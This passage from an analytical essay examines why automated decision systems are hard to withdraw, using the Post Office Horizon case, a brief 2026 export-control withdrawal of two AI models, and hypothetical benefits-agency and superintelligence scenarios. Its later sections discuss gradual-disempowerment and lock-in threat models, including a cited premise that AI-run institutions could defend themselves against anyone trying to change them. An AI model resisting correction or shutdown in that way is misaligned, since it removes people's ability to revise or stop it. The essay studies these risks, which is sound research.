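The Post Office is a state-owned company, and self-employed subpostmasters run most of its branches. Its Horizon system, supplied by Fujitsu, has recorded branch transactions since about 1999 and calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the subpostmaster had to make up the difference. Software errors could make Horizon show a shortfall when no money was missing. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon's records. In May 2024 Parliament quashed such convictions in bulk.

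A rule of evidence gave Horizon's records great weight, although the system never had formal authority to convict anyone. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly (discussed in a submission to the government by PROBabLE Futures, an academic research project, 2025). Parliament repealed it on the advice of the Law Commission, the official law reform body. *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (New Law Journal, 2025) explains that since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

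A defendant could rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence needed to do so, such as error logs. A jury that could not examine the software had little choice but to accept its output. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the jury kept the right to decide, while Horizon had much of the real authority.

Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that the presumption should cover only types of instrument that courts already recognise as generally trustworthy. Mason writes that it was never meant to admit every kind of electronic record, and that computer scientists do not presume that all software is reliable. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* asked for views on changing the presumption. Later that year, Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to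 justice in a digital age* was still calling for urgent reform, and the ministry seems not to have announced a decision since.

The Post Office had stopped prosecuting subpostmasters on Horizon evidence by about 2015. This took away the most damaging part of the system's authority without changing the software, which has proved much harder to remove.

By 2021 the Post Office was arranging to leave Fujitsu, and it extended the contract to March 2024 with an option for another year. It then tried to move Horizon out of Fujitsu's data centres but had to "pivot back" to them, as The Stack reported. In 2025 the Post Office extended the contract to March 2026. It also gave up on building its own replacement, New Branch IT, and turned to outside suppliers (TechRadar, *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*). That November it agreed another extension, to March 2027.

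The notice for that extension, the Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), lists what makes Horizon hard to replace. Horizon combines five systems, for financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail. It is written in outdated versions of software languages, and its design makes any change difficult. Similar products are on the market, but none meets all of the Post Office's needs without much further work. A sudden change of supplier would disrupt branches, cause problems in moving the data and put know-how at risk. The notice also warns of "sunk costs", but the expenses it describes, of running two systems at once and managing the exit, are switching costs.

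The list calls for some caution, because the Post Office had to describe leaving as very difficult in order to extend the contract lawfully. Public bodies normally have to let suppliers compete for a contract. The regulation the Post Office relied on allows an extension without competition if a change of contractor is impossible for economic or technical reasons and would cause significant inconvenience or duplicate costs. The rule is sensible in an emergency, but it also makes a contract easier to extend without competition the harder the system is to leave.

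Each extension looks cheap next to the alternative. The latest will cost about £41 million, or 4.8 per cent of the original contract value of £846.7 million. The total value of the contract has grown to £2.479 billion. The replacement contracts are worth £410 million before tax. *UK digital procurement roundup May 2026* (Horton, 2026) reports that £269 million of this is for Accenture, a consulting firm, and £141 million is for OneView Commerce, which will supply new till software. Extending for a year postpones that spending but doesn't avoid it. The outcome resembles that of the agency that waits each year for a ruling that doesn't come, though extending may have been the right choice every time, because the Post Office has had no finished replacement on any of the renewal dates.

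The Post Office signed its contract with Accenture in June 2026. Accenture will first take over running Horizon, and the new system will come later. The Post Office delayed signing for the till software three times, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026), but by August it had agreements with OneView Commerce and with Escher, which will supply another component (the Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*). Fujitsu will support Horizon until a formal exit date. According to the 2025 notice, a further extension of six to twelve months may be necessary, which would keep Fujitsu involved until some time between September 2027 and March 2028. Branches could still be using Horizon after that, under a different operator.

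### Two AI models withdrawn for less than three weeks

A more recent withdrawal did involve modern AI. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company could give any foreign person access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). American users lost access too, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to check everyone's nationality.

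In late June, the department let Anthropic release the models to specific trusted partners. It ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026), and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

Accounts differ on why the models came back. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* credits extra safeguards Anthropic had added. DW reports that the company would cooperate with the government on a protocol for AI. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) says it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. None suggests that the government lifted the restrictions because customers could not cope without the models, although their difficulties could have added to the pressure.

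A senior Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. This helps explain how one department could impose the controls and lift them within three weeks, since few others could block either decision.

Nobody seems to have published a good account of what users did in the meantime. The order did not apply to Anthropic's older models, and developers who had named a fallback model could have switched with little effort. Others may have waited, as some officials did during the ban on Claude.

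The order removed access to a product but did not revoke anyone's grant of authority. An insurer that had been using Fable 5 to decide claims would have lost the model, but it could have kept letting AI decide them by switching to another one. The Post Office did the reverse with Horizon when it ended the prosecutions but kept the product.

### Do the mechanisms predict the delays?

The table compares these cases with the removal of Claude from US military systems. Time to exit runs from the order or decision to leave, not from the first complaint.

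| System | In use | Who could order the end | From order to exit | What took over | Mechanisms present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2016–2019 | Ministers or a court | Days | Officers using other evidence | Defenders who expected savings; burden of proof on claimants |
| SyRI | 2014–2020 | Ministers, parliament or a court | Almost immediate | Nothing directly | Few |
| Exam grades | Four days in August 2020 | Ministers and the regulator | Same day | Teachers' grades | University places that depended on the grades |
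| Horizon | About 1999 to now | The Post Office or its owner, the government | Over five years so far | A new operator, then new software | Complements; switching costs; rules on evidence and procurement |
| Claude in the US military | 2024–2026 | The president or defence secretary | About seven months | Other suppliers' AI | Complements; security approvals; users who waited |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Under a year | The Commerce Department | Same day, then restored | Unknown | Too brief to tell |

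The time between the order to remove a system and its exit fits the account of complements fairly well. Little else depended on SyRI, and it stopped at once. Claude had many connections and took months to remove, while Horizon does five jobs in thousands of branches and is still running. Johnson and colleagues found the same pattern in their 40 cases. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than algorithms built into a larger bureaucracy, where removing one could force changes elsewhere in what they call a "domino effect".

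Constituencies and rules seem to matter more before the order to stop a system than after it. Robodebt lasted nearly three years after the first public outcry but ended within days of the decision to stop. Its victims were scattered and often poor, and its defenders were in government. An organisation that plans only for the technical work of removal could badly misjudge the total delay. A better data export would save almost no time if switching the system off takes three days but admitting the fault takes three years.

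The cases provide little evidence about network effects between organisations. They also can't show whether exit became harder *over time*, which path dependence in the narrow sense requires. That would take estimates of how hard it was to leave the same system at two different dates, and nobody seems to have published these for any of the systems. Horizon's old programming languages suggest that it became harder to leave as it aged, but its five-in-one design may have made it hard to leave from the beginning. By contrast, Redden and colleagues list PredPol, a program that forecasts where crimes will happen, as in use by the Los Angeles police from 2009 to 2020. The police could drop it after all that time because officers can patrol without a forecast.

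Court orders may instead explain why some systems were withdrawn and others stayed. They ended SyRI and helped to end Robodebt. But Johnson and colleagues found that decisions took much longer for systems ended by courts or regulators than for the others. In Idaho, lawyers spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts to win a settlement about an algorithm that cut home-care budgets. The longer times don't show that courts cause delay, since people mostly sue when an organisation has already refused to give way.

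Scandal explains even less about how long it takes to withdraw a system. Horizon contributed to one of the worst miscarriages of justice in modern English history, and it has outlasted all the others in the table. Public anger probably helped persuade the Post Office to leave. In November 2025 a spokeswoman told The Independent that it wanted to be off Horizon "as soon as possible". But the Post Office could not leave while it lacked replacement software.

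A more serious alternative explanation is that Horizon stays only because it provides the tills and accounts that post offices need. That explains why the Post Office needs some system and why nobody proposes going back to paper, but not why moving to a different one has taken more than five years. Bad management might explain the delay, since the Post Office failed to build its own replacement and a better-run company might have succeeded. It is hard to tell from outside whether complexity or poor management caused the delay, because a complicated system gives managers more chances to fail.

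Several explanations can fit six cases equally well, and all six are cases that somebody chose to write about. No one has counted the systems that nobody tried to end. Some of them work well, so their owners have no reason to remove them. Others may be so deeply embedded that officials who know about a fault never propose removal. If so, lists of attempted withdrawals omit the most locked-in systems and make revocation look easier than it is. The lists could also make revocation look harder than it is, because offices drop small systems without telling anyone.

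Public registers would help fill the gap. Redden and colleagues recommend that governments at every level list their automated systems. They also suggest asking how long each cancelled system stayed in place after people raised concerns, and what it took to stop it. If a register also recorded the date of the order, the date of the exit and what took over the decisions, researchers could compare the scandals with the ordinary cases. The benefits agency's director could then look up how long similar agencies took to bring their officers back.

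## Whether the mechanisms strengthen as AI becomes more capable

In most of the earlier cases, people could do the system's job about as well as the system did, or the job could be left undone. A more capable AI system might make such better decisions than people that returning authority to them would make many decisions worse. It might also be very good at rewriting the software that ties an organisation to an older system. Greater capability could therefore make authority easier to move to another AI system but harder to return to people.

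### The argument for growing dependence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over economies, cultures and governments without any AI system seizing power. The part of their argument that concerns dependence runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
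2. As AI gets better and cheaper, institutions use it for more of this work and need people less.
3. People then have less leverage. They can still vote, but a strike matters less, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.
4. Losses in one area bring losses in others. Companies that earn more from AI, for example, can spend more on lobbying for laws that favour it.

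Kulveit and colleagues also expect organisations to stop investing in human skills before AI can replace them, much as the law graduates in the agency's example train for something else. Competition is a separate cause that speeds all this up, because firms and countries that hold back fall behind. Dependence could still grow without competition if AI is more useful.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that institutions run by AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years or longer. One premise is that such institutions could preserve their goals by storing many digital copies of them, comparing the copies and correcting any errors. Another is that the world's main powers could make an institution strong enough to defend itself against anyone who wanted to change it.

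The assumption here is that AI systems obey an order to stop, so the premise about systems defending themselves in this way doesn't apply. The premise about preservation still does. When officers at the benefits agency retire, their successors read the rule on irregular earnings a little differently, so its application gradually changes even though nobody has amended it. An AI system could apply the same reading for forty years. That would remove an accidental source of change, but a minister could still change the rule on purpose.

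An AI system that obeys valid orders may still obey only a few people. A commenter in a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the online forum LessWrong thinks concentration of power is more likely than the complete disempowerment of humanity. If so, a small group could stop the systems at any time, but no one else could take back any authority.

In another discussion there, *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a commenter argues that *corrigibility*, roughly an AI system's readiness to accept correction, would solve the problem. The commenter uses the word in a particular sense that may require more than obeying an order to stop. Obedience alone would guarantee only the last step of a revocation, and the agency would still have to find a thousand officers.

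### Is the dependence permanent?

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Historically, people who lost out to a technology often organised against it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The paper adds that the workers AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. It also argues that dependence is unlikely to develop in the same way everywhere, because the United States, the European Union and China have such different institutions.

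These are good reasons to expect conflict, but they give less reason to expect people to win it. The looms and threshing machines stayed in use despite the resistance to them. The critique itself predicts an "AI-loyalist" bloc of companies and workers whose income depends on AI. That bloc would be large and would oppose taking authority back.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. People may keep the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how all of these would disappear.

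Lock-in is usually partial, too. If one claim in ten involves irregular earnings, the benefits agency could hand only those 4,000 claims a week back to human officers. It would need a hundred officers instead of a thousand, and it would end the wrongful refusals that the audit found.

An argument that lock-in is permanent also needs a mechanism that outlasts new technology. Stephenson's railway gauge has survived for two centuries, but lorries and aircraft took much of the railways' traffic without anyone having to change it. The blog Cold Takes had argued for very long-lasting lock-in, but its post *Weak point in “most important century”* describes this as one of the weakest points in the blog's argument and calls the original discussion "pretty hand-wavy".

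New technology will probably displace any particular AI system as well. But while railways lost traffic to other kinds of transport, an AI system is likely to be replaced by a better AI system. That would end the old supplier's hold without returning any decisions to people. New technology is therefore a strong reason to doubt that any one system will be permanent, but a much weaker reason to doubt that dependence on AI in general will last.

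### AI makes replacement cheaper

Much of the work of leaving a system is rewriting software, which AI now does well. Airbnb used AI to convert nearly 3,500 software test files to a new format in six weeks, a job it had expected to take 1.5 years of engineering time by hand (Covey-Brandt, *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs*). *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) reports that AI helped Google move complex YouTube models to a different software framework 6.4 to 8 times as fast as engineers could by hand, with experts reviewing the results.

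Google has also been adapting its programs to a new type of processor. Ranganathan and Dobson (2025, updated December 2026) report in *At Google, the future is multiarch* that the company has moved about 60,000 packages. With newer models, its AI tool's success rate at repairing failed tests rose from 30 to 73.5 per cent in little more than a year. Most of the difficulty came from "configs and boring stuff" rather than the deep technical differences between processors that engineers had feared.

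These are companies' accounts of their own projects, and results are worse for harder programs. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026), an AI agent rewrote 12 features of a shopping-mall business system in use for over two decades. The agent had one attempt at each, without human help. Its versions were 92 per cent equivalent to the originals for simple features, at an average cost of $1.66, but only 47 per cent equivalent for the most complex ones, at $10.28. In Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), a test of rewriting working programs in another programming language, the best model scored 69.83 per cent in October.

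Somebody still has to accept even a good rewrite. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI-assisted projects at Bloomberg, the financial data company. AI helped produce 2,333 proposed changes. When the study ended, the teams that owned the software had adopted 729 of them and had not decided on most of the rest. The slow part was reviewing, testing and deploying the changes, which the owners had to do.

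Owners adopted 34.2 per cent of the changes in the project where Bloomberg could build and test the software beforehand, but 10.5 per cent in the project where some mistakes would appear only when the program ran. The programs in the first project were also more alike, so better testing may not explain the whole difference.

Checking may also take less work. Lingamneni (2026), in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, used AI to generate tests that run an old program and its replacement on the same inputs. Across three programs, the new version matched the old one in every accepted test. But a new system that perfectly matched the benefits agency's old one would wrongly refuse the same people. Officers or auditors would still have to decide which differences from the old system are improvements.

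In the earlier formula, $R = F + kw$, AI mainly reduces $w$, the cost of reworking one connection. It has less effect on the cost of security approvals and contracts, which is part of $F$. Cheaper programming also encourages departments to build more connections. If $w$ fell from £500,000 to £100,000 while the number of connections grew from 24 to 120, removal would still cost £15 million. These studies give good reason to expect $w$ to fall substantially, although none of them involved replacing an AI system that decides claims.

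### Reclamation gets more expensive

The price of a given level of AI performance has also been falling roughly tenfold or more a year. But as with the price cut from a supplier with idle chips, the direct saving is small compared with the salaries of a thousand officers. If a 13-fold fall cut the supplier's charge from £2 a claim to about 15p, the agency would save £3.7 million a year, while the officers would cost £40 million at £40,000 each. A further 13-fold fall would save it less than £300,000.

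Low prices matter more because of what they lead the agency to do. When a decision costs 15p, it can reassess every claimant three times a year instead of once, so that payments keep up with people's earnings. By the sixth year it makes six million decisions a year instead of two million. Suppose AI has also made the software around the system much cheaper to rework:

| | First year | Sixth year |
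|---|---|---|
| Connections to rework | 6 | 40 |
| Cost of each | £500,000 | £50,000 |
| Other costs of changing supplier | £3 million | £2 million |
| Total cost of replacement | £6 million | £4 million |
| Decisions a year | 2 million | 6 million |
| Officers needed for reclamation | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Hiring and training them, at £10,000 each | £10 million | £30 million |
| Extra yearly cost of officers over AI | £36 million | £119 million |

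Replacement now costs a third less, although the agency has many more connections. Reclamation costs three times as much to begin and more than three times as much to sustain, before counting software changes. The director could drop the extra assessments and manage with a thousand officers, but some claimants would then wait up to a year for the right payment.

AI could also help the officers. If software collected the documents and checked the arithmetic, and this let each officer decide 120 claims a week instead of 40, a thousand officers could handle all six million decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, such help lowers the effort an officer needs to become informed. But if the software also drafts the decision and officers mostly approve it, the system keeps the real authority. Whether it gets harder to take authority back depends partly on whether AI increases the number of decisions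 faster than the number each officer can properly make.

The gap in quality between AI and people may matter more than either. Suppose officers get five claims in a hundred wrong, and a new AI system gets one in a hundred wrong. Returning six million decisions a year to officers would cause 240,000 more mistakes. A perfect system would raise that only to 300,000, because benefit claims mostly have a right answer and officers already get 95 per cent of them right. Designing medicines or planning a city's transport has no such limit, so if a system keeps improving at these tasks, returning them to people could mean a greater loss of quality every year.

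### Networks, defenders and votes

More capable AI can both weaken and strengthen network effects. It can turn an officer's letter into a file that a landlord's system accepts, so offices run by people could join networks that would otherwise exclude them. But it cannot make the officer answer within a second, and more landlords and banks may come to expect answers that fast as more of them use agents.

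The constituencies for keeping AI in place probably shift as well. If suppliers become easy to replace, competition will reduce their profits, and each will have less to gain from defending its contract. But better and cheaper decisions please more claimants, managers and neighbouring agencies, and these groups would oppose a return to human officers whichever supplier had the contract.

Voting rules do not change as AI becomes more capable. AI might need only an afternoon to find every regulation that mentions an AI system's confidence score, whereas American regulators took years to remove credit ratings from their rules. But the Senate would still need 67 votes to override a president's veto.

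Rapid progress may also lead the agency to wait longer, since it has reason to delay any decision that costs money to reverse. A director who says the next version will be better has a stronger case when the last three versions were better, so it is harder for outsiders to tell whether the director is being patient or making an excuse.

### How the mechanisms combine

Some obstacles add up. If the agency must pay £1 million to end the contract and £12 million to rework its software, leaving costs £13 million, and a better contract can save at most £1 million of that.

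Other mechanisms block each other's remedies. The ten agencies that would all rather leave their shared system could leave at no cost if the ministry ordered them to leave together. If the supplier persuades the minister not to give the order, the agencies need a subsidy or an agreement among themselves, and may get neither. The supplier's influence and the agencies' need to leave together would each matter much less without the other. An auditor who estimated the two obstacles separately and added them would therefore find both small and wrongly conclude that leaving was easy.

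Delays can add up, as costs do. If a system had defenders like Robodebt's and was as complex as Horizon, people would take a long time to condemn it, and a long time to remove it even after that.

The mechanisms can also strengthen one another. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a loop in which urgent, attention-grabbing issues use up a government's resources. The government loses the capacity to deliberate, so it delegates more to AI and eventually cannot revise the values its systems follow. In the paper's account, this process ends in a stable state that institutions reach by responding sensibly to local incentives.

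But such a loop sustains its own growth only if it is strong enough. Suppose every ten new connections to the agency's system win it enough supporters to bring about four more connections. Ten initial connections would then lead to a total of about 17. If every ten led to ten or more, growth would continue until something else stopped it. Opposition of the kind that *Why do we need social singularity?* describes weakens the loop, perhaps enough that growth levels off. Nobody has measured the strength of these loops for AI in government, so the evidence doesn't support confident forecasts in either direction.

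### Kept because it is better, or kept although it is worse

An agency is locked in to an inferior AI system when officers would do better, counting everything that matters to the people affected, but the agency keeps the system because changing is too expensive or because someone blocks the change. An agency may also keep a system for decades because it makes better decisions than officers would, which is persistence without this kind of lock-in.

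To tell the two apart, the agency can ask whether it would choose AI or officers if it had neither and could start either one free of charge. If it would choose AI, it is keeping the present system on its merits, and if it would choose officers, it is keeping the system because it is already in place.

The test can mislead in at least two ways. An agency might choose AI only because its neighbours already use it, even though they would all prefer officers if they could choose together. Similarly, in Hila's model, each user does best by staying with AI even after its quality has collapsed. The agency might also compare AI with the officers it could hire next month instead of those it could have after two years of training. If the officers look worse only because the agency stopped training them, part of AI's apparent advantage comes from the earlier decision to adopt it.

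More capable systems will probably survive on their merits more often, so critics who count every long-lasting system as a trap will be wrong more often. But merit can still lead to lock-in, because a system that deserves its place for ten years gains connections and supporters during that time. If the law then changes, or the supplier retrains the model and its decisions get worse, there may be a better option that the agency now finds too hard to switch to.

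### A superintelligent system with standing authority

Suppose a government gives authority over its electricity grid, hospital waiting lists, tax assessments and welfare payments to a superintelligent system, one far better than people at almost every mental task. The authority has no expiry date, but the system would stop as soon as the government validly ordered it to.

Much of the historical evidence would still apply to more capable AI, because it is about people and organisations. Departments would build on the system's answers, companies that profit from it would lobby, and a minority could block a bill to remove it. The government might need many months to find every connection to the system, as the Pentagon did with far weaker AI.

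Most of the evidence about how organisations escape dependence on a system would no longer apply as AI becomes more capable. When the exam algorithm was withdrawn, teachers' grades were ready to replace it. The Pentagon had three other suppliers, and the Dutch government could stop flagging suspects. Each organisation either had an alternative of roughly comparable quality or could stop doing the work. A power grid has to keep running, and people might be far worse than AI at running it. In the laboratory, groups abandoned a worse platform for a better one. If AI is the better platform, those experiments suggest that people will move towards it and give little reason to expect them to return.

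The government could still replace the system if another superintelligent one existed. But officials might not be able to tell which governed better, and would then have to rely on other AI systems to compare them. People could still choose the supplier, but they would have little real authority over the decisions.

Officials might be afraid to give the grid's AI system an order even if it would obey. Suppose engineers relied on the system's forecasts to run the grid with almost no spare capacity, saving billions. Ordering the system to stop would then risk blackouts until they had built new power stations. Aghion and Tirole's $c$, the cost of reversing a project under way, would be so high that officials might let almost any decision stand.

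The same system could make it much easier for people to take back control if they asked it to. It could design a grid that human operators can run, write their manuals and train them in simulations. The government would have to ask while the spare capacity still existed, and pay for that capacity in years when it seemed wasteful. A superintelligent system makes such preparation easier than ever, but also makes it seem less necessary.

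Authority is also harder to take back when it covers many services. An agency that takes back one service can borrow staff from others. If twenty services depend on the system and each needs a thousand trained officers, taking them all back at once requires 20,000 officers, and every department competes for the few people who still know the work. Taking back one service a year would ease the shortage, but the officers in the first service would have to keep pace with nineteen other services that still need answers within a second.
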